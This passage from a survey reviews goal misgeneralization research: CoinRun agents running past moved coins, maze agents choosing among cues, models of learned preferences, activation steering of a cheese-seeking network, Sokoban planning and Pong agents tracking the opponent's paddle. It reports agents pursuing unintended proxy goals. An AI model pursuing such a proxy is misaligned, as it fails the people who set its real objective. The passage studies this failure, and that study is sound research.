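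They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, the reward depended on an object's color, shape or texture, and the model could alter objects to find out which. Its prompt contained four example games that covered only two of these features, and the test game used the third. Chinchilla succeeded only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. When the test feature was texture, it also did much worse if the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the answer.

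### Language-model agents

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify a paper's author and guesses "Maxwell." Maxwell's name now appears in the text, as it would if someone who knew the author had written it there, so the model may then treat the guess as fact. They argue that further training on a model's own outputs, which developers use to turn language models into assistants, reduces this problem. Results for a pure text predictor therefore don't carry over directly to current agents.

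*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests how a model responds to claims in its own reasoning. The researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence in the agent's voice, which falsely claimed that it had rechecked the grid and found its second choice to be the correct move. In the 201 cases where this move differed from the agent's eventual choice, the agent always switched to the inserted move if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7. When that probability was 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. Comparison with a neutral sentence indicated that the content of the claim mattered more than the interruption.

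This shows that the agent relies on the claims in its reasoning, which is often sensible because that reasoning is usually based on the grid. Self-delusion would require the agent to treat its own uninformed guess as evidence. A closer test would be to have the agent guess a fact it cannot know, then check whether its later answers are more confident than if a coin flip had supplied the same guess.

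*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) studies models that predict the effects of an agent's actions from past records. In a simulated system, a hidden factor influenced both the recorded actions and their results. As the factor's influence grew, the squared error of a model trained on the records rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed near 0.040.

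Agents' improved task performance is harder to attribute to causal knowledge. On simulated household tasks, agents succeeded 37.3% of the time with an ordinary sequence-based world model and 49.6% with Song and Cai's causal method. But agents given the true causal graph succeeded only 42.5% of the time, about the same as agents with no world model (41.8%). On simulated customer-service tasks, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% without changing the graph. Much of the gain seems to come from how the agent receives and uses the information.

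### A wrong prediction about the model's own action

The prize-or-frog game shows a non-causal model of an agent's own actions more clearly than any of the driving or robot failures. A network that brakes when its brake light is on outputs only actions, so its behavior doesn't show what it predicts braking will do. The sequence model also predicts results, and it predicts a prize with certainty after a choice it made at random. Unfamiliar input can't explain this error, because half of the expert's games start with the same choice. Nor can a different goal, because the error is in a prediction and would be there whatever the model was trying to obtain.

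The model's probabilities are correct for the expert's games, but they fit the stagehand's world just as well, so we can't tell from them whether choosing a box affects where the prize is. The error comes from using these associations to predict the effect of an intervention. It would therefore be misleading to say that the model has a false theory of how boxes work.

The case is also clearest in theory, where the probabilities are known. A trained network that keeps pulling a losing arm may be treating its own actions as evidence, or it may just have learned to repeat itself. A tester could distinguish these explanations by also asking the network to predict the result. In the box game, the tester would show it the same opening choice twice, marked once as the expert's and once as the network's own random draw. A network that takes account of who acted should predict a prize with probability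 1 after the expert's choice and ½ after its own. Ortega and colleagues' analysis implies that it can learn this only if its input marks the difference, since they recommend treating an action and its intervened version as two entirely different symbols.

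## CoinRun: going to where the coin used to be

An agent trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data, which protects it from the self-delusion of a model that continues someone else's records. But it still can't separate two features that always appeared together in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built the best-known example from CoinRun, a simple video game. They call this failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new environment the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

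*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents cope with levels they haven't seen. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles in between, some of which move, kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

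Langosco and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for getting the coin. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right end, beside a wall. The reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded nothing else. The network received one frame at a time and had no memory, so it had no history of past actions to copy, unlike the cars that stalled at green lights.

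### Moving the coin

In the first test, the coin was at a random spot that the character could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles on the way.

This result shows that the agent wasn't heading for the coin. It also makes unfamiliar input an unlikely explanation, because an agent confused by the picture shouldn't be able to finish the level. In the slides for a conference talk, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent whose view was corrupted by a change in contrast. They class that as a failure of capability, in which the agent's skills don't carry over. Moving the coin left the skills intact and changed only whether they earned a reward.

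The agent's behavior doesn't depend much on how it was trained, either. The convolutional network in *Understanding RL Vision* trained on ordinary CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as the original agent, and it also ran past moved coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that has memory. Averaged over ten training runs, their agents also scored poorly when the coin was in the middle of the level, because they typically ignored it and went to the end.

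Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show a *CoinRun* level where their agent passed the coin, reached the right wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin still visible behind the agent. An agent that had passed the coin only because it was busy with obstacles would have had plenty of time to go back.

Moving the coin does not show whether the agent is heading for the wall, for the place beside the wall where the coin used to be, or simply to the right.

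### Does the agent ignore the coin completely?

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it often, because levels are narrow and the coin tends to be in the way. An agent's collection rate therefore needs to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected 59.13% of the coins. Their baseline was a program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It collected 55.50%.

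A difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in a test of that size, but it doesn't show that the agent was attracted to coins. The baseline program does nothing to avoid monsters. The trained agent survives longer, so it bumps into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the whole difference.

Making the coin invisible is a better comparison, because the agent and its skills stay the same. If the agent collects fewer coins when it can't see them, it must have been responding to them. Shah and colleagues ran this test and found that their agent's reward was nearly identical with visible and invisible coins, so it had evidently been hitting the coins by accident.

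Langosco and colleagues also compared their agent with a baseline policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent reached the end of the level without collecting the coin slightly less often than this policy would have. The agent may have been slightly drawn to the coin. But the measure counts only runs that reach the end of the level, so it would also fall if seeing a coin in an odd place made the agent die or get stuck more often.

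After Armstrong and colleagues retrained their agent to go for the coin, it collected 71.70% of the coins. The original agent's score was 22% of the way from the random program's score to that figure, and some or all of its advantage over the random program came from skill at staying alive. "Ignores the coin almost completely" is a fair description of these agents, though the evidence for "completely" is good for Shah and colleagues' agents and weaker for the others.

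### What two percent of the levels can teach

To test whether the network could recognize a coin away from the wall and learn to steer toward it, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. With just 2% of such levels, the agent ran past the coin far less often in tests, and larger shares reduced this further. Since the network and the reward were unchanged, the original failure must have come from what the original training levels had in common.

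In the original levels, a policy that goes for the coin and a policy that goes to the right end always earn the same reward, so the training data can't determine which of the two goals the agent learns. The 100,000 layouts varied enough to teach the agent how to handle new obstacles, but the coin was at the right end in all of them. Adding more levels of the same kind wouldn't help, just as extra frames from the harbor keeper's window didn't.

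What the agent learns then depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to reach some solutions more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy (a goal that coincides with the intended one in training) rather than the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or the agent makes progress toward it more often. "Go right" plausibly has both advantages over "find the coin and go there," but the experiments don't separate their effects.

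Armstrong and colleagues' retraining method makes the ambiguity explicit by producing two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right and one for reaching the coin. Their software, ACE (a proprietary product of their company, Aligned AI), produced these by comparing frames from the training levels with frames from 50 new levels in which the agent received no reward. A person then identified the correct function by choosing between two pictures, and 100,000 further steps of training on that reward produced the agent that scored 71.70%. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, without the person's choice, scored 65.42%.

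In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out how rare "distinguishing" levels can be before training may fail. In a distinguishing level, an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall well short on the true goal. Suppose these levels make up a share α of training, and total reward in any level is between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops a little short of the best possible average, say by ε. If α is no larger than ε, training may therefore return the proxy-following policy.

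When the coin is placed randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, a policy that always runs right picks up more than half of the moved coins by accident, so it loses less than 1% of the maximum reward on average. That small loss was evidently enough to change what the agent learned, but the theorem only establishes when failure is possible, so 2% isn't a general threshold. In three simple maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 1% of the total in one game and about 10% in the other two. Langosco and colleagues didn't try shares between 0 and 2%, so the minimum for CoinRun could be below 2%.

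Moderate variety in the coin's position during training can be enough for an agent to learn to collect the coin, even when it doesn't cover the positions used in testing. Shah and colleagues spread the coin evenly over the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent collected coins placed anywhere in a level. It had never seen a coin in the first 80% of a level in training, so it can't have found those coins by remembering where coins lie.

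Engineers often won't know which feature to vary, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary searches for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. An agent that always runs right has little regret when the coin is at the end and a lot when the coin is somewhere else, so the adversary will tend to choose levels where the coin has been moved, even if no one has identified its position as the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is nearly as low as possible can't misgeneralize on any mixture of the levels the adversary can choose from.

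In practice, their strongest version worked even when distinguishing levels were as rare as 1 in 100,000, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which is rarely available. The adversaries also failed if they could not find or create a distinguishing level. The method assumes that the reward is correct in those rare levels, as it was in CoinRun by design.

### What the critic values

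The critic might have learned that coins are valuable even if the actor never learned to fetch them. Langosco and colleagues checked this by feeding the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without.

The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In maps of which pixels most affected the estimate, the end wall had at least as much weight as the coin. The coin sometimes showed up on these maps, so the critic may have responded to it slightly, but any effect was too small to appear in the averages. These results rule out the hypothesis that the critic had learned the right goal and only the actor had not.

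The critic's estimates were accurate in training. A character beside the end wall was always about to get the coin, so the wall predicted reward very well, though it did not cause it. The estimates became wrong only when someone moved the coin away from the wall.

### A wall the agent can walk through

Everything the actor had done so far was consistent with both "go to the wall" and "go right". To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. The actor had therefore learned to move in a direction, not to head for the wall or the coin's old place beside it. This section's title describes going to a place, which fits the critic better than the actor.

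In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall. If the actor had been moving toward the states the critic valued most, it would have stopped there or come back after passing through the wall. The actor and critic had learned different proxies, although they share the layers that process the image.

The way actors learn from their critics suggests how this can happen. In the training levels, approaching the wall always means moving right, so a critic that assigns high value to being near the wall trains the actor only to move right. After training, the actor chooses its moves without the critic, so nothing corrects a mismatch between them. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

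One weakness of the wall test is that it creates a situation training never covered. Each training level ended as soon as the character touched the coin, so the actor had no chance to learn whether to stop at the wall. Continuing through the wall may reflect a preference for going right, or it may be what the network outputs when nothing in view calls for a different move. The test is strong evidence about what the actor does, but weaker evidence that its goal is to get as far right as possible.

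Since the critic and the actor disagree, the agent may have no single model of what brings reward. A tester who examined only the critic would conclude that the wall matters and predict that the agent stops there, but it did so in none of the 114 cases. The critic has learned something about which situations precede reward, while the actor has learned which moves to make. An agent of this design can work well in training without combining the two.

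### Agents and devices

Saying that the CoinRun agent "pursues" anything requires a definition of having a goal, since a program that always outputs "right" could hardly be said to have a goal. Langosco and colleagues adopt a definition from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of describing a system. We can describe it as a device, by giving its response to each input, or as an agent, by giving a goal and assuming that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it.

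Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of situations and actions in one run. Each kind of description assigns it a probability:

p_agt(τ) = Σ P(τ | goal) × P(goal)

p_dev(τ) = Σ P(τ | device) × P(device)

where the sums run over all the goals and all the devices under consideration. If agent and device are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

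They tested the definition on a 20 × 20 grid, where any accessible square could be the goal. A script, rather than a network, generated four types of trajectory: the shortest path to a goal in its usual place, the shortest path to the usual place after the goal had moved, the shortest path to the goal wherever it was, and a failure of capability. In the last type, the script moved at random for up to 50 steps unless it reached a memorized path, which it then followed. In the table, a lower value of −log p means a better description.

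| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The second row is the gridworld's version of CoinRun. A goal description makes that trajectory millions of times more probable than a description by responses does, even though the goal isn't the intended one. For the random moves, the device description is about 14 times more probable. So the formula separates the two kinds of failure, at least on examples scripted to be clear cases of each.

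CoinRun is a harder case because its proxy is so simple. Suppose a character on the same grid walks 19 squares straight to the right, until it reaches the edge. Describing it as an agent means picking its goal from 400 possible squares, while describing it as a device means picking one of only four responses to the sight of an empty square ahead. Leaving aside the first step, both descriptions fit every step equally well, so the device description is favored by about 100 to 1. Goals explain behavior better when a system has to respond differently to similar-looking squares, as on a route with many turns.

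A CoinRun agent has to time its jumps and dodge monsters, so a full list of its responses would be long. But Langosco and colleagues didn't compute the two probabilities for CoinRun. They acknowledge that useful assumptions about the range of possible goals are hard to find and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. Classifying the agent as goal-directed therefore depends on watching it play.

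Even if a policy were clearly classified as an agent, it might have learned only responses to cues. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level without looking ahead, so it is purely reactive. It still counts as an agent, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of its moves than a list of its weights. In this sense, having a goal depends on which description works best and implies little about what happens inside the network.

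Shah and colleagues also define goals by behavior, but they require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new environment. They count it as capable if a little extra training or prompting would make it perform the task well. Without this condition, an agent that had lost the ability to reach the coin but competently did something else would count as having the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent seems to meet this condition. Armstrong and colleagues' retraining took 100,000 steps, or 0.05% of the original training, and reaching the coin mostly required running and jumping, which the agent could already do.

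### A mistaken belief or a different goal?

In the training levels, going right leads to the coin, and reaching the coin brings the reward. The same data also fit a shorter causal chain, in which going right brings the reward directly and the coin has no effect. The two chains make different predictions only if someone moves or removes the coin, which never happened in training.

Three kinds of agent would run past a moved coin. The first seeks reward but has learned the shorter chain, so its causal model is mistaken. The second has learned the correct chain, but its goal is to get as far right as possible. The third is a network that has learned only when to run and when to jump. The tests on CoinRun rule out the coin, the wall and general confusion as explanations of where the actor goes, but they don't rule out any of these three agents.

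They are hard to tell apart because the policy never observes its reward after training. The reward isn't in the image, and the network's weights no longer change, so running past coins gives the agent no sign that anything is wrong. With the charging robot, the tester could fill the battery and see whether the robot still went to the lamp. CoinRun has no equivalent test because nothing on the screen shows whether the agent has received its reward.

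*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test of what an agent intends. If guaranteeing an outcome makes the agent change its behavior, that outcome was among its reasons for acting. Putting the coin in front of the CoinRun agent nearly guarantees that it gets the coin, but the agent still heads for the end of the level. An agent trained with varied coin positions takes the coin and no longer heads there. By this test, only the second agent intended to get the coin.

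The test assumes that the tester and the agent share a causal model, which is in dispute for the CoinRun agent. If the agent had learned the shorter chain, it wouldn't see a coin placed in front of it as a guarantee of anything valuable. It would keep running right whether it was after the reward or the right-hand side. The test does establish that getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for the agent's behavior.

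Letting an agent see its reward doesn't always solve the problem. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know, and whose input included the reward it had just received. In training it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose wrongly, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties and did far worse than if it had moved at random. If the agent had known how to use this evidence, it should have given up any false belief that following brings reward. But no partner had ever misled the agent during training, so it may never have learned that a penalty is a reason to stop following.

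## Maze agents forced to choose between cues

In CoinRun, moving the coin tested whether the agent would follow the coin or a direction, and it followed the direction. In mazes, experimenters can run the same kind of test on many pairs of cues. They take two features that always went together in training, separate them, and count how often the agent goes to each. With enough pairs, they can work out what the agent pursues.

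### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner, varying the region's width from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but location kept influencing them until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer always earned the reward. One possible reason is that heading for the corner still took the mouse most of the way to the cheese.

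A misleading location may also be harder to unlearn than a misleading object. In the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels when the misleading cue was the corner as when it was a dish that usually held the cheese.

In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with the reward at a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, so location did not predict the reward. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

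The third experiment used keys and chests. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and opening each one uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

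Unlike the corner, the keys cause reward, because no chest opens without one. The agent's mistake was to keep collecting keys when extra ones could no longer increase its reward.

### Which yellow?

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a problem with the original gem test, which seemed to show a preference for color over shape. The agent sees a shrunken image of the maze. Shrinking erased the line in about half of the sampled levels but the gem in only about 20%, so in many mazes the agent wasn't choosing between two visible objects.

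They built 5 × 5 mazes in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose it.

The explanation is that the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid alone. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can see a green line but not a red one. An agent can earn the full reward in training with either grid, so which one it relies on is arbitrary and varies with the seed. With black backgrounds, the agents' preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the gem and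 the red line.

Agents trained to find a red line on black had only one grid to use, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, a result for which Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation. They also found rare outliers. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

### Choices among 24 objects

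*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) extended the method to hundreds of pairs. Agents moved around 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a certain color (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step.

Brown and Young trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, each on one object. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. For testing, they added the color green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

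Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is a demanding assumption. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. An agent that chose A over B, B over C and C over A would fit no set of scores.

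The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This is an average over 298 agents, including additional agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in view. Part of this accuracy is probably easy to get, because the agents typically didn't pursue most objects, and separating a few attractive objects from many ignored ones doesn't require a finely graded ranking.

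In these mazes, agents generally followed shape over color, the opposite of what the gem result suggested. They were drawn most strongly to crosses and least strongly to black, perhaps because the walls were also black. Their preference also depended on the particular object, so there seems to be no general answer to whether such agents follow color or shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds.

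Agents kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favored blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could then change the agent's final preferences considerably.

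### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences from the sequence of training goals alone. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each color and shape, and simulates how training changes them.

The model first gives every object a value

v = φ · S w

where φ lists the object's features, w holds the ten numbers, and S is a table of how readily agents learn each feature and how far learning about one spills over to others. If a maze contains only the goal, the model's probability of reaching it is p = σ(v). With two objects, the probability of reaching A first is

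exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model then simulates a training stage by adjusting w in small steps to increase

J = p + τ h(p)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest at p = ½. The second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and the adjustments stop once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. A second stage starts from the numbers that the first one left. Finally, an outer loop tunes S, τ and the starting value of w until the predictions match the measured choices as closely as possible. That takes 57 tuned numbers, which all 298 agents share.

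The fitted τ is 0.698, so each stage raises its goal's value to about 1.43, at which the agent reaches the goal 81% of the time. The fitted S determines how the increase is divided. For a red cross, about a third goes to red and two thirds to cross. The table applies the fitted numbers to three training histories, assuming for simplicity that all values start at zero and each stage runs until the values stop changing.

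| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the last row, red already had a high value when the second stage began, so the red cross's value had to rise by only 0.83 to reach 1.43. Cross therefore ended up with little more than a third of the value it has in the first row, while diamond kept nearly all of its value. This simulated agent would choose a red diamond more often than a red cross (51% to 40%), even though its most recent training rewarded only the cross.

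The model predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear choices, or 79% if we ignore how often the agents reached neither object. Brown and Young's main measure is the average KL divergence between predicted and observed frequencies, which is zero for perfect predictions. The model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. No model that adds up feature values could have scored below 0.125, even with separate values fitted to each agent. The model scored 0.153 on training histories it hadn't been fitted to, so overfitting is not a concern.

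In a harder test, the model was fitted only to one-stage agents and then used to predict two-stage ones. The divergence was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that used only the last goal. A version given both goals but not their order had a divergence of 0.202, so the order matters much less than which goals the agent had.

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. Preferences varied a lot between seeds in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, so the patterns across many agents are more trustworthy than the individual examples. All the agents had the same kind of network.

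### Moving the cheese inside the network

Experiments with objects show which object an agent goes to, but not how its network represents that object. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network inside one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which was trained to reach cheese placed somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze.

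They first tested the agent in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The agent therefore had no single fixed goal, and tended to head for the cheese when it was near.

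About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 that were active at the cheese's position. To check that the network used them, they took the agent at a fork in one maze and replaced these channels' activations with those from a second maze. This changed the agent's most probable move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choices largely by carrying the cheese's position, though they carry some other information too.

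Mini and colleagues then removed the cheese from the maze and set a single activation in one channel to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the direct path to each target square and calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of making each correct move. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. These are probabilities per move, not the share of runs that reached the target. At 0.7 per move, the chance of following a 10-step path without deviating is about 3%, although an agent that strays can still reach the target. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from the route to the corner. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that they didn't find.

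The researchers could influence the agent's attraction to the corner separately from its attraction to the cheese. They made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese in 100 test mazes. They made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version whose path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go there. The two edits also worked when combined. However, adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it less likely to go to the corner.

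The edits show that the network contains a fairly separate signal for the cheese's position, and that later layers can turn that signal into a route even when there is no cheese. Experiments on objects alone could hardly establish this, because moving real cheese changes the image, and the network could be responding to the whole image at once.

The edits are less informative about the agent's goals. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the subtraction may have stopped the network from detecting the cheese without changing how strongly cheese attracts it. Setting an activation by hand may likewise be equivalent to showing the network cheese that isn't there.

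### A goal or a ranking of cues?

Consistent choices are evidence against the idea that unfamiliar input has merely confused the agent, since a confused agent shouldn't rank new objects consistently and walk to them. They are also evidence against the simplest kind of cue response, in which each move is tied to a particular scene. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) gives a clear example of that response in an agent trained to cross a grid containing lava, whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent solved the training task consistently but got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent that gets stuck has lost its capability.

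The cheese agent is more flexible. Its mazes have only one route between any two squares, so the right turn at a fork can depend on walls far away. A rule like "move toward the yellow thing" would often lead it into a dead end. The network can somehow combine a target with a new layout, and in that sense the results favor the explanation that it learned a different goal over the explanation that it learned responses to cues.

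But a ranking of visual features would produce equally consistent choices. A wheeled machine could steer toward the brightest lamp it detects without any model of what happens when it arrives. It would choose a 100-watt lamp over a 60-watt one and a 60-watt lamp over a 40-watt one, so it would also choose the 100-watt lamp over the 40-watt one. With some noise in its sensor, its choices might fit Brown and Young's scores quite well.

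Their own results strengthen this reply. Latent policy gradients predicts most of the agents' choices, even though it adds up the values of an object's features and does not represent the consequences of reaching the object. As Brown and Young point out, it closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of how animals learn to associate cues with food. That model predicts the same blocking effect, in which an animal that already expects food from one cue learns little about a second cue presented with it. The consistency of the agents' choices is therefore not evidence that they have a causal model, correct or mistaken.

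Two details fit a ranking of cues particularly well. The agent that tried to reach the keys in its inventory was pursuing images it could never collect. The cheese agent's choices seem to depend on the straight-line distance to the cheese as well as the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how soon it gets there. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about the straight-line effect because the two distances are closely correlated.

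A better test would keep the features the same and change the consequences. Suppose that picking up a nearby key locks the door to a room with three more. An agent that wants as many keys as possible and knows the door will lock should leave the nearby key until last, while an agent that is merely drawn to keys should take it at once. Failing the test would not rule out a goal, since the agent might want keys but never have learned how such doors work.

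The puzzle game Sokoban often poses this kind of problem. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a Sokoban agent that had learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game. The paper counts an agent as planning if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

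For each square of the board, researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's activations whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than classifiers given only the board. The predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network began with an obvious but impossible route and replaced it with a longer one. Changing these internal plans steered the agent toward different moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported similar representations of plans and causal tests on 24,000 data points from standard levels.

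An agent trained only on reward can therefore learn to predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions. The evidence from the cheese agent doesn't show this, because its 11 channels indicate only where the cheese is now. The Sokoban agent's activations also indicate where the boxes will go.

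## Pong: following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

In the video game Pong, agents learned to rely on the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball they had to hit. Two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The first to reach 21 points wins. Researchers report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so a perfect win is 21. A player that moves at random gets about −20.7.

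Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that successful Pong agents use the opponent's paddle to tell where the ball is (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). Neuwirth and Riley had already suspected that agents trained on their own version of the game did the same (*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, 2021).

### A second way to see the ball

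The computer opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, even while the ball is moving away. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames. The Pearson correlation between them was 0.996, so the paddle's height accounts for about 99% of the variation in the ball's height.

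The ball's height determines where the opponent's paddle goes and where the agent's paddle should go. It is a common cause, as air pressure was for the barometer and the storm, but the ball is visible on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents rely on the opponent's paddle anyway because the ball flickers. Neuwirth and Riley's results fit this explanation. The ball in their game was originally only 2 pixels wide, and when they enlarged it, the resulting agent outperformed all their others and could compete against a person.

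Training hardly penalizes an agent for following the opponent's paddle. Suppose the agent aims its own paddle at a weighted average of the opponent's height and the ball's height, with 70% of the weight on the opponent. If the opponent lags 4 pixels behind the ball, the agent's aim is off by 2.8 pixels. Its paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it still hits the ball. If someone moved the opponent's paddle 60 pixels away from the ball, the agent's aim would be off by 42 pixels and it would miss.

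### Hiding the opponent and freezing it

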